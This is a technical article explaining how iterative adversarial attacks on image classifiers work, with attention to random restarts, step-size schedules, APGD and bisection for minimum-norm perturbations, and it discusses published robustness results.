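# Random restarts and shrinking step sizes in iterative adversarial attacks

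## How an iterative attack searches for a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, with its size measured by a norm, that makes a classifier give a wrong label. On images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers look for such perturbations mostly to measure robustness. If a strong attack fails, the model may be hard to fool, but a single success proves that it can be fooled on that input.

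Most of these searches are iterative. In the standard setting, the attacker has full access to the model, computes which way to change each pixel to make the classifier perform worse, moves the input a short step in that direction, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. Attackers commonly also repeat the run from random starting points and shorten the steps as a run proceeds, hoping to fool the model more often or with a smaller change.

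### The classifier and the allowed region

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each of $C$ classes. It predicts the class with the highest of the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. If $y$ is the true label, the margin $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$ is the difference between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

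Attacks commonly measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$ with one of four norms. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed pixel values, $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Changing 100 values by 0.01 each gives $\ell_0 = 100$, $\ell_1 = 1$, $\ell_2 = 0.1$ and $\ell_\infty = 0.01$, while changing one value by 1 gives 1 in all four norms. An attacker who minimises $\ell_0$ therefore ends up with a few strong changes, and one who minimises $\ell_\infty$ ends up with a faint change everywhere. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes this range from sparse to dense perturbations.

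The radius $\epsilon$ is the largest norm the attack may use. Together with the valid pixel range it fixes the allowed region:

$$S(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, a common choice is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight brightness levels out of 255.

### The PGD update

Misclassification is a poor objective to optimise directly because its value jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Attacks therefore maximise a differentiable surrogate loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) lists the two usual ones: cross-entropy, $-z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, and the margin loss, $-z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$, which is the margin with its sign reversed.

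Projected gradient descent (PGD) steps along the gradient of the surrogate loss and then projects the result back into the allowed region. (It climbs, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) For $\ell_\infty$ the update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\,x+\epsilon]}\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x^{(k)}$ the point after $k$ steps, $g^{(k)}$ the gradient of the surrogate loss at that point, and $\alpha_k$ the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by $+1$, $-1$ or 0, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\alpha_k$, however weak its gradient. The inner clip cuts each value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and the outer clip keeps it a valid pixel. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and steps of $2/255$, a pixel starting from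 its original value reaches the edge after four steps in the same direction and stays there until its gradient changes sign.

For $\ell_2$ the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs:

$$u = x^{(k)} - x + \alpha_k \frac{g^{(k)}}{\|g^{(k)}\|_2}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x + u \cdot \min\big(1, \tfrac{\epsilon}{\|u\|_2}\big)\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the perturbation after the step. If it is longer than $\epsilon$, the second formula shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. The final clip cannot move the point out of the ball, because $x$ is itself a valid image and clipping never moves a pixel farther from its value in $x$.

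It is easy to forget to clip the perturbed image to $[0,1]$. The short PGD function in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* clips only the perturbation, to $\pm\epsilon$. This is fine for teaching, but it lets the attack "succeed" with pixel values that no valid image can have. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Counting each pass as a query, a run of 100 steps uses about 200 queries.

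PGD builds on two earlier attacks. The fast gradient sign method (2014) takes a single step of length $\epsilon$, and the basic iterative method (2016) takes many smaller steps, starting from the original input. In 2017, Madry and colleagues added a random start, so the attack begins at a random point in the allowed region. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls PGD and the basic iterative method nearly identical apart from the random start. R+FGSM, a one-step attack, had already used a random first move, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats PGD with random starts as the many-step version of R+FGSM.

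The attack jumps first because the original input can be an unusually bad place to compute a gradient. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports that in some trained networks, local maxima of the loss sit very close to the clean image and mislead a one-step attack. It credits an earlier paper with the idea of taking a random step to escape them. Training can cause this problem because, according to the tutorial chapter, a network trained against PGD from a fixed start may learn a shallow slope exactly at the training points, with steep slopes right beside them.

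### Two tasks and one curve

The updates above belong to a fixed-radius attack, which looks for any misclassified point within $\epsilon$ and comes back with success or failure. The share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards is its robust accuracy at that radius. A minimum-norm attack looks for the closest misclassified point:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

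and comes back with a distance. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which adjusts its own radius as it runs, is of this type.

A list of distances contains the success-or-failure answer for every radius at once. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compute the robustness-perturbation curve from it as

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \text{share of inputs with } d(x) > \epsilon$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance found for input $x$, or 0 if the model gets the clean input wrong. In practice one sorts the distances and sweeps a threshold along them. A fixed-radius attack needs a separate run for each radius to draw the same curve, or a binary search over the radius for each input, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, give this as a selling point of their tunable version of FMN.

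Suppose a first attack finds the five invented distances in the left column. A second attack improves the distance only for input D, and a third improves it only for input E.

| | First attack | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Input B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Input C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input D | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Input E | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
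| Robust accuracy at radius 1.0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 1.5 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Median distance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean distance | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Someone who tests at radius 1.0 will conclude that the second attack is much stronger than the first and that the third is no better. At radius 1.5, they will conclude that the third is much stronger and the second is no better. The mean reflects both improvements, while the median reflects neither. Because the mean equals the area under the complete curve, it is a fair way to weigh fooling the model more often against needing a smaller change. If a paper claims that its restarts cut the mean norm by 4%, the success rate at the radius people care about may have risen by twenty points or not at all, and readers need the curve to tell which.

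The choice of radius also affects how real models rank. Scionis and colleagues took robustness estimates from AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of four attacks, and changed the radius from the one that the public ranking RobustBench uses. Seventeen CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking under $\ell_2$.

### How a search misses a point that exists

If the surrogate loss were concave in the input, every local maximum within the allowed region would be a global one, and a climb with sensible steps would get there from anywhere. Neural networks give no such assurance, and the trouble starts well before neural networks. Gowal and colleagues illustrate it with a linear classifier on a one-dimensional input with three classes. Put invented numbers on their example: the radius is 1, the true class is 0, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logit differences to

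$$z_1 - z_0 = 0.8\,\delta - 1, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1.2\,\delta - 1$$

The margin loss is the larger of the two. To the right of $\delta = 0$ it rises to $-0.2$ at the edge, where the label is still correct. To the left it rises to $+0.2$, where the model misclassifies the input. A run that starts anywhere on the right climbs to the right edge and stays there. Changing the step-size schedule doesn't help, because the gradient points the wrong way at every step. Each random start has an even chance of landing on the left, so at least one of two random starts succeeds in 75% of cases.

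Gowal and colleagues then repeated the experiment a million times with random linear classifiers, counting only the inputs for which an adversarial point existed. With three classes and two random starts, PGD found one 96.16% of the time. When a perturbation could reach only one of the two wrong classes, the success rate fell to 92.39%.

Iterative attacks on images can also miss adversarial points that exist. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four CIFAR-10 images for which PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts found no adversarial point, but a set of targeted runs, each pushing the input towards one chosen wrong class, did. Plots showed that the loss around these images was smooth, but in a large part of the allowed region its gradient pointed away from the adversarial points.

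The surrogate loss can also be higher at a point the model classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies. Take a three-class model whose softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At one point the true class has 0.40 and its rivals 0.30 each, so the label is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another the true class has 0.45 and one rival 0.50, so the label is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.80. Of these two points, an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first, which doesn't fool the model. The margin loss doesn't have this defect. Its global maximum is positive if an adversarial point exists, as Croce and Hein (2020) observe in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, though an attack may not reach that maximum.

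In their 2020 measurements over 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, PGD with momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$ left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Some of the gap may come from gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to the attack although the model isn't robust. For example, multiplying all logits by a large constant doesn't change the predicted labels but can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

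### Keeping the best result

Since any one run may go astray, attackers run several and keep the best result for each input. On a deterministic model this can never hurt. If run $r$ finds distance $d_r(x)$, then after $R$ runs the attack reports

$$d(x) = \min(d_1(x), \dots, d_R(x))$$

and the minimum of a longer list is never larger than that of a shorter one. For a fixed-radius attack, an input counts as broken if any run broke it. The choice has to be made input by input: if one run fools the model on inputs A, B and C and another on A, B and D, each leaves a robust accuracy of 40% over five inputs, but together they leave 20%. The rule applies within a run as well. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations hand back the last point they visited, which need not be the best.

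The guarantee compares $R$ runs with the first of those same runs. It says nothing about whether ten runs of 100 steps beat one run of 1,000. Nor does "never worse" mean better. In SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a software tutorial on this very technique, a single PGD run already brings robust accuracy on 20 images to 0%, and the two further runs have nothing left to do. (The text calls the model robust, but the code loads an ordinary pretrained network.)

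The argument holds only if the model is deterministic. If a model draws fresh random noise for every prediction and classifies a clean image correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 evaluations, even without an attack. Best-of-many scoring would count that mistake as a successful attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns of this inadvertent drop in accuracy, and its evaluation uses a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack.

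An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest distance, however many times it is run. A misclassified valid image at distance 0.9 proves that the smallest distance is at most 0.9, but the search can't rule out another at 0.5. The measured curve of robust accuracy therefore lies on or above the true one, and a better attack can only reduce it. Lower bounds on the distance require other methods, such as exact solvers or convex relaxations, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact verification was often intractable even for modestly sized networks.

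### Three things called a restart

A random restart runs the attack again from a new random starting point, with the step size reset to its initial value, and the attack keeps the best result over all runs. Gowal and colleagues count runs, so their "two restarts" means two runs in total, but other authors may mean two runs after the first. A minimum-norm attack has no fixed region from which to draw the new point. FAB, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), therefore starts at half the norm of the best perturbation found so far, so its later runs depend on the earlier ones.

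Auto-PGD (APGD) is a PGD variant that halves its step size when progress stalls. At each halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there with the shorter step. Croce and Hein also call this a restart, but it narrows the search within a single run, whereas a random restart widens the search by starting from a new random point.

A warm restart keeps the attack at its current point and resets the step size to a large value. The term comes from schedules for training neural networks. A long step may move the search out of a poor local maximum, but it would not help in the one-dimensional example above, where long and short steps lead to the same wrong edge.

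Papers mix up random restarts with restarts from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein specify that the cross-entropy version of APGD in AutoAttack runs "without random restarts", but each run still restarts from its best point whenever the step size halves.

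## Choosing the step size and reducing it during a run

A fixed-radius attack keeps $\epsilon$ constant, so the only length it can schedule is the step size $\alpha_k$. (FMN also decays its radius, but it is a minimum-norm attack.) PGD needs a schedule more than ordinary gradient ascent does. Ordinary gradient ascent moves in proportion to the gradient, so it slows down near a smooth maximum, where the gradient is small. PGD's sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so a pixel takes the same size step whether the maximum is near or far.

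### One pixel and one peak

Take a single pixel with perturbation $d$, and let the attack maximise

$$f(d) = -|d - 0.53\,\epsilon|$$

Suppose the model errs only when $d$ lies between $0.52\epsilon$ and $0.54\epsilon$. Starting from $d = 0$ with sign steps of $0.25\epsilon$, the run visits 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.50, 0.75 and so on, in units of $\epsilon$. It keeps alternating between 0.50 and 0.75, on either side of the peak, so running more iterations would never fool the model.

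Now halve the step, starting again from $0.50\epsilon$, the best point so far:

| Step | Points visited | Smallest distance to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25\epsilon$ | $0.50\epsilon$, $0.75\epsilon$ | $0.03\epsilon$ |
| $0.125\epsilon$ | $0.50\epsilon$, $0.625\epsilon$ | $0.03\epsilon$ |
| $0.0625\epsilon$ | $0.50\epsilon$, $0.5625\epsilon$ | $0.03\epsilon$ |
| $0.03125\epsilon$ | $0.50\epsilon$, $0.53125\epsilon$ | $0.00125\epsilon$ |

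The first two halvings make the swings narrower but don't improve the best point. After the third, the run finds the adversarial perturbation. Each halving reliably reduces the worst-case distance from a peak to the nearest visited point, because a run that jumps over a peak with steps of length $\alpha$ has visited a point within $\alpha/2$ of it.

A new random start could also reach the target, because it shifts the whole grid of visited points. The grid spacing is $0.25\epsilon$ and the target is $0.02\epsilon$ wide, so each start has an 8% chance of hitting it, and shrinking the step takes much less computation here.

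Using short steps throughout would work well in this example, where 17 steps of $0.03125\epsilon$ lead straight to the target, because there is only one peak. When there are several peaks, short steps climb the nearest one, while a long step can carry the point across the dip between two of them.

The step can also shrink too fast. If the attacker starts with a step of $0.25\epsilon$ and halves it after every iteration, the steps add up to less than $0.5\epsilon$, and the run stops short of the peak however long it lasts. A pixel that starts at one edge of the allowed interval and needs to reach the other must move $2\epsilon$. The steps of a run should therefore add up to at least $2\epsilon$, and preferably several times that, since pixels change direction on the way.

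Reducing the step size doesn't help when the loss is linear. The gradient is the same everywhere, so each pixel moves in one direction until it reaches the edge of its interval and stays there. With steps of $0.25\epsilon$, this takes four steps from the original image and at most eight from a random start. The pixels end at the corner of the box where the loss is exactly at its maximum. A network's loss usually combines the behavior of both examples. Some pixels reach an edge and stay, while others keep reversing direction, and a shorter step helps only those that reverse.

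### Tuning a constant step

The simplest schedule is no schedule. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, published a small tuning experiment for a constant step. They attacked their own CIFAR-10 model, which they had trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$ (about 0.031). Each setting had five random starts. Robust accuracy came out as follows:

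| Iterations | Step 0.005 ($0.16\epsilon$) | Step 0.01 ($0.32\epsilon$) | Step 0.02 ($0.64\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Repeated runs of one attack varied by about 0.05 points, so most of these gaps are real, though small. The shortest step gains 0.8 points from the extra iterations, as expected if 20 iterations were too few to reach a peak. The longest step gains almost nothing, which is consistent with a run jumping over peaks. Carmon and colleagues chose a step size of 0.01 with 40 iterations.

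They also list two settings from earlier work, both with 20 iterations: a step of 0.007 from a random start, and a step of 0.003 from the original image. Twenty steps of 0.003 add up to 0.060, which is enough to move a pixel from its original value to either edge of the allowed range, but not quite enough to cross the full range of 0.063. Adding a random start without increasing the 0.003 step would therefore slightly limit the attack.

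A step size tuned at one radius doesn't carry over to another. A step of 0.01 is about a third of the radius at $\epsilon = 0.031$, but at $\epsilon = 0.008$ it is longer than the radius. Carmon and colleagues retuned for each radius, trying steps of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 at $\epsilon = 0.008$, and steps of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 at $\epsilon = 0.039$. When a robustness-perturbation curve is drawn from fixed-radius runs, using a single absolute step size would make the attack weaker at some radii than at others and distort the curve. Setting the step as a fraction of $\epsilon$ is safer.

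The tuning gained at most 0.9 points, the difference between the worst and best cells of the table. Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to reduce the same model's robust accuracy to 59.53%, about three points lower than any constant step in the table did.

### Schedules fixed in advance

A stepwise schedule cuts the step size at set iterations. Gowal and colleagues usually began their tuning with a step size of 0.1 and divided it by ten after half of the $K$ iterations and again after three quarters. With $K = 100$, this gives 50 iterations at 0.1, 25 at 0.01 and 25 at 0.001. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, a step of 0.1 is over three times the radius, so a pixel can cross its whole interval in one step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the usual radius is 0.3, the same step is a third of the radius. Gowal and colleagues warn that the schedule needs tuning for each optimiser, model and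 dataset.

Those values are for Adam, an optimiser common in network training. Adam divides a running mean of each pixel's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps its sign, the pixel moves by about the full step size. If the gradient alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, the running mean nearly cancels, and with the common averaging constant of 0.9 the move shrinks to about 5% of the step size. Adam therefore damps the oscillation in the one-pixel example even before the step size decays. This may be why Gowal and colleagues found Adam less sensitive to the step size than the sign function. They also found exceptions, such as models with saturating activations like the sigmoid, where sign steps were more efficient.

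They also report that the popular recipe of sign steps, cross-entropy and a constant step of about $\epsilon/10$ was suboptimal on every model and dataset they had tested over the past year. Their own recipe changes the optimiser, the loss and the schedule all at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant step.

The same problem affects other attacks with decaying steps. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, attribute oscillation near a local maximum to constant steps. Their Adam-based attack shrinks the step by a factor of about three over ten iterations. On ImageNet models without adversarial training, though, a schedule had no room to improve the success rate. Against Inception-v3, their attack and the basic iterative method both succeeded on 100% of images, and PGD on 99.8%. The gains appeared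 only when they tested the images on other networks. On Inception-v4, for instance, images made with their attack succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a momentum attack with a constant step. Better transfer helps an attacker without access to the target, but it is not evidence that decay finds more adversarial points within a radius.

Cosine schedules lower the step smoothly and, with warm restarts, raise it again at the start of each cycle. Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism*, uses

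$$\alpha = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac12(\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\Big(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

where $t$ counts iterations since the last reset and $T$ is the length of the cycle. If $\alpha_{\min} = 0$ and $T = 10$, the step is still at 90% of its maximum after two iterations, at 50% after five and at 10% after eight. The ten steps add up to $5.5\,\alpha_{\max}$, so a pixel can cross its full interval within a cycle only if $\alpha_{\max}$ is at least $0.36\epsilon$.

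A reset can free the search only if the new step is long enough. For example, if the one-pixel loss has a dip at $0.2\epsilon$ and a higher peak beyond it at $-0.3\epsilon$, a run that has settled at $0.53\epsilon$ needs a step longer than $0.33\epsilon$ to land on the far side of the dip. Resetting the step to $0.5\epsilon$ can get it across, but no number of cycles will if each reset is only to $0.25\epsilon$. The long step may also move the run away from a good point without finding a better one, so the attack has to save its best point before each reset.

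Li reports an average success rate of 46.3%, "9.27% higher than PGD". The attack also uses a variant of Nesterov momentum, which extrapolates from the change between the last two gradients, so the improvement may not come from the cosine schedule alone. The main support for the schedule itself is the argument about escaping local maxima.

### Random step lengths

*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) disrupts the oscillation without reducing the average step size. At every iteration, the attack draws a separate step length for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and $2a$, and multiplies it by the sign of that pixel's gradient. The average step length stays at $a$ throughout the run.

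In the one-pixel example with $a = 0.25\epsilon$, drawing the step length at random removes the grid. Once the run is near the peak, each draw has about a 4% chance of landing in the target, because the target is $0.02\epsilon$ wide and the draw covers a range of $0.5\epsilon$. Over 50 iterations, the chance of at least one hit is about 87%, whereas a fixed step of the same average length had no chance of hitting it. Random steps work less well with thousands of pixels, because the pixels all keep jumping and seldom land in their targets at the same time.

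As a test of the step rule this comparison is unusually clean. Both attacks start at random, follow the signs of the gradient and run for the same number of iterations. Chiang and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained models from Madry and colleagues, with these robust accuracies:

| Model and radius | Iterations | PGD, constant step | WITCHcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
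| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

Random step sizes clearly help on MNIST, where 100 iterations with them do better than 500 without. On CIFAR-10, their advantage is 1.12 points after 20 iterations but only 0.09 points, or nine images in 10,000, after 100. Chiang and colleagues say the advantage on CIFAR-10 grows with the number of iterations, based on a plot that averages eight trials, but in their own table it nearly vanishes. They also found that PGD did better with a tuned constant step than with the one used in the table, so part of the advantage at 20 iterations probably came from a poor choice of step size for PGD.

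### How APGD sets its own step

None of the schedules so far depends on how the run is going. APGD checks whether the loss is still rising and cuts the step only if it isn't. The attacker has to choose only the number of iterations.

The first step has length $\eta = 2\epsilon$, which takes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its interval, wherever it started. From then on, each update adds momentum:

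$$z^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

where $P$ is the projection into the allowed region. The point $z$ is where an ordinary PGD step would go. APGD covers three quarters of that distance and adds a quarter of its previous move. For example, a pixel that has been resting at $+\epsilon$ when its gradient turns negative goes to $-0.5\epsilon$ instead of all the way to $-\epsilon$.

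At certain checkpoints the attack looks back over the iterations since the last checkpoint and halves $\eta$ if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

Croce and Hein added the second condition to break cycles in which a run passes the 75% test without making progress. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises a little three times and then drops back, three quarters of the updates count as successes.

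APGD returns to the best point it has found each time it halves the step size. A shorter step makes the search more local, so the search should take place around the best candidate.

On the one-pixel loss from above, starting at $d = 0$, the first six updates move $d$ to 1, $-0.25$, 0.375, 1, $-0.34$ and 0.33, in units of $\epsilon$. The run then cycles near 1, $-1/3$ and $1/3$. By the first checkpoint of a 100-iteration run, only 8 of 22 updates have raised the loss, so APGD halves its step to $\epsilon$ and returns to $0.375\epsilon$, the best point so far.

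The checkpoints are fixed fractions $p_j$ of the iteration budget, rounded up to whole iterations. They start with $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 0.22$ and continue with

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06)$$

The gaps are thus 0.22, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13, 0.10, 0.07, and then 0.06 twice. For 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves the step at every one of them, the run looks like this:

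| After checkpoint | Step | In brightness levels at $\epsilon = 8/255$ | Updates with this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $2\epsilon$ | 16 | 23 |
| 22 | $\epsilon$ | 8 | 19 |
| 41 | $\epsilon/2$ | 4 | 16 |
| 57 | $\epsilon/4$ | 2 | 13 |
| 70 | $\epsilon/8$ | 1 | 10 |
| 80 | $\epsilon/16$ | 1/2 | 7 |
| 87 | $\epsilon/32$ | 1/4 | 6 |
| 93 | $\epsilon/64$ | 1/8 | 6 |
| 99 | $\epsilon/128$ | 1/16 | 0 |

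The halving at checkpoint 99 comes after the last update, so the smallest step the attack can use is $\epsilon/64$, which is small enough for the one-pixel target. Even with the fastest possible decay, 58 of the 100 updates use a step of $\epsilon/2$ or more.

Since the checkpoints scale with the budget, the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a full 100-iteration run. The longer run doesn't reach its first checkpoint until iteration 220. Croce and Hein tested budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations and found that the loss rose more slowly under larger budgets but ended higher. Anyone who stops an APGD run early, or uses intermediate results from a long one, will therefore underestimate the attack. PGD with a constant step size mostly levelled off after a few iterations. Only extremely small steps kept improving for longer, and their final results were no better. The number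 of iterations alone is therefore a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength.

### APGD against PGD on 43 models

In 2020 Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. They ran PGD with constant step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without APGD's momentum. Every attack used 100 iterations and five random starts. They repeated the comparison for three surrogate losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss (which they call CW), and their own difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits so that rescaling the logits does not change the loss.

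| Loss | Models where APGD beat the best of six PGD versions | Mean robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step $\epsilon/4$ | Mean robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The model counts are more impressive than the means because they compare one APGD attack with whichever PGD version worked best on each model, and choosing that version takes six times the compute. The means use the PGD version that was most often the strongest.

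Both attacks in the means use the same loss and momentum, so the difference comes from the step rule, which combines the shrinking step and the return to the best point. The experiment doesn't separate the two. The difference ranges from 0.84 to 1.94 points, but the typical gain is smaller. In the per-model results for cross-entropy, the median gain is only 0.25 points, and a single model, on which robust accuracy fell from 13.33% to 4.48%, accounts for about a quarter of the total. On most ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD with a sensible constant step was already within half a point of APGD. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to CW lowered the mean by over four points, several times as much as changing the step rule did.

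Under $\ell_2$ the schedule hardly mattered. On five CIFAR-10 models with cross-entropy, all six PGD versions and APGD came within 0.21 points of each other. A plausible reason is geometric. At a maximum on the surface of an $\ell_2$ ball, the gradient points straight outwards, so a step of any length followed by projection returns to the same point. Unless the loss curves very sharply there, the run can settle without reducing the step size. In the $\ell_\infty$ box, a pixel whose best value lies inside its interval keeps jumping around that value unless the step size shrinks.

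### When the longest step wins

A constant step of $2\epsilon$ was the worst choice for plain PGD on most of the 43 models, but it was the best by a wide margin on a few, which are also the main cases where APGD did worse. The first three models below are ordinary. The last three were trained with the methods listed, and their developers had claimed robust accuracies of 60% or more. The PGD and APGD columns all use cross-entropy, and the PGD runs don't use momentum.

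| Model | PGD, $\epsilon/10$ | PGD, $\epsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\epsilon$ | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% | 59.53% |
| Madry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% | 88.50% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
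| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.77% | 26.93% |

Croce and Hein think these defences probably mask their gradients. If nearby gradients lead to useless local maxima, a PGD run with steps of $2\epsilon$ has an advantage because it samples widely instead of climbing carefully. Each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its allowed range or the other, so the run jumps between corners of the box and tests up to a hundred distant points, loosely guided by the gradient. They call this an "informed random search".

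APGD starts with the same long step but soon shortens it. On a misleading loss surface, few updates raise the loss, so the 75% test fails and the attack halves its step and returns to the best point so far. This narrows the search around a point of little value, although it is the right response on an ordinary model. Momentum also seems to weaken the attack somewhat, perhaps because it pulls the iterates back from the corners. On the feature-scattering model, PGD with steps of $2\epsilon$ left 57.31% accuracy without momentum and 61.15% with it.

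Including $2\epsilon$ when tuning a constant step is therefore useful, mainly as a check for unreliable gradients. If it gives a robust accuracy several points lower than $\epsilon/4$ does, the gradients are probably unreliable and even the lower figure is still far too high. On the feature-scattering model, the step size that gave the lowest robust accuracy still overestimated it by more than 20 points compared with AutoAttack, whose four attacks include one that uses no gradients.

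## Searching for the smallest perturbation

A fixed-radius attack does not minimize the size of the perturbation. Under $\ell_\infty$, PGD pushes most pixels to the edge of their allowed interval, so a successful run usually returns a perturbation of norm $\epsilon$, even if one half that size would also succeed. To find a smaller perturbation, the attacker has to reduce the radius, either between runs or during a single run.

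### Bisection over the radius

Bisection adjusts the radius between runs of a fixed-radius attack. The attacker starts with an interval from 0 to a radius at which the model is known to err and runs the attack at the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new upper end if the attack succeeds and the new lower end if it fails.

Ten halvings narrow the interval from 16/255 to 1/64 of a brightness level, or about 0.00006 on the scale from 0 to 1. With 100 PGD steps per run, the ten runs take 2,000 queries per input, and five random starts at every radius would take 10,000. Four halvings are enough if the perturbed image has to be saved as an 8-bit file, because they narrow the interval to a single level.

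The upper end of the interval is certain, but the only evidence for the lower end is a failed attack. Suppose the closest adversarial point lies 5.2 levels away. If every run finds an adversarial point when one exists within its radius, the search tests radii of 8, 4, 6, 5, 5.5 and so on, and ends at 5.203. But if the first run, at 8 levels, misses the adversarial points, the search moves to the interval from 8 to 16 and never tests a radius below 8. The other nine runs test 12, 10, 9, 8.5 and so on, and all succeed. The search ends at 8.016, which is 54% too large even though the final interval is only 1/64 of a level wide.

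False failures do the most damage early in the search. By the fifth run the interval is one level wide, so a false failure raises the final answer by at most about half a level. It therefore makes sense to use random restarts on failed runs, especially early ones. If every run after an early failure succeeds, the search ends just above the radius that failed, which is a good reason to attack again at that radius.

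Mura and colleagues tried bisection with APGD on 128 CIFAR-10 images. They started from the interval between 0 and 32/255 and halved it five times, so the first run used a radius of 16/255. The median distance was 0.062 after each of the first three runs and 0.054 after the fourth and fifth. These figures match the tested radii 16/255 and 14/255, truncated to three decimal places. HO-FMN, their tuned version of FMN, found a median of 0.053. They present this as the better solution, but five halvings leave an interval 1/255 wide, and 0.053 lies inside the one between 13/255 and 14/255, so this test cannot distinguish the two methods' medians.

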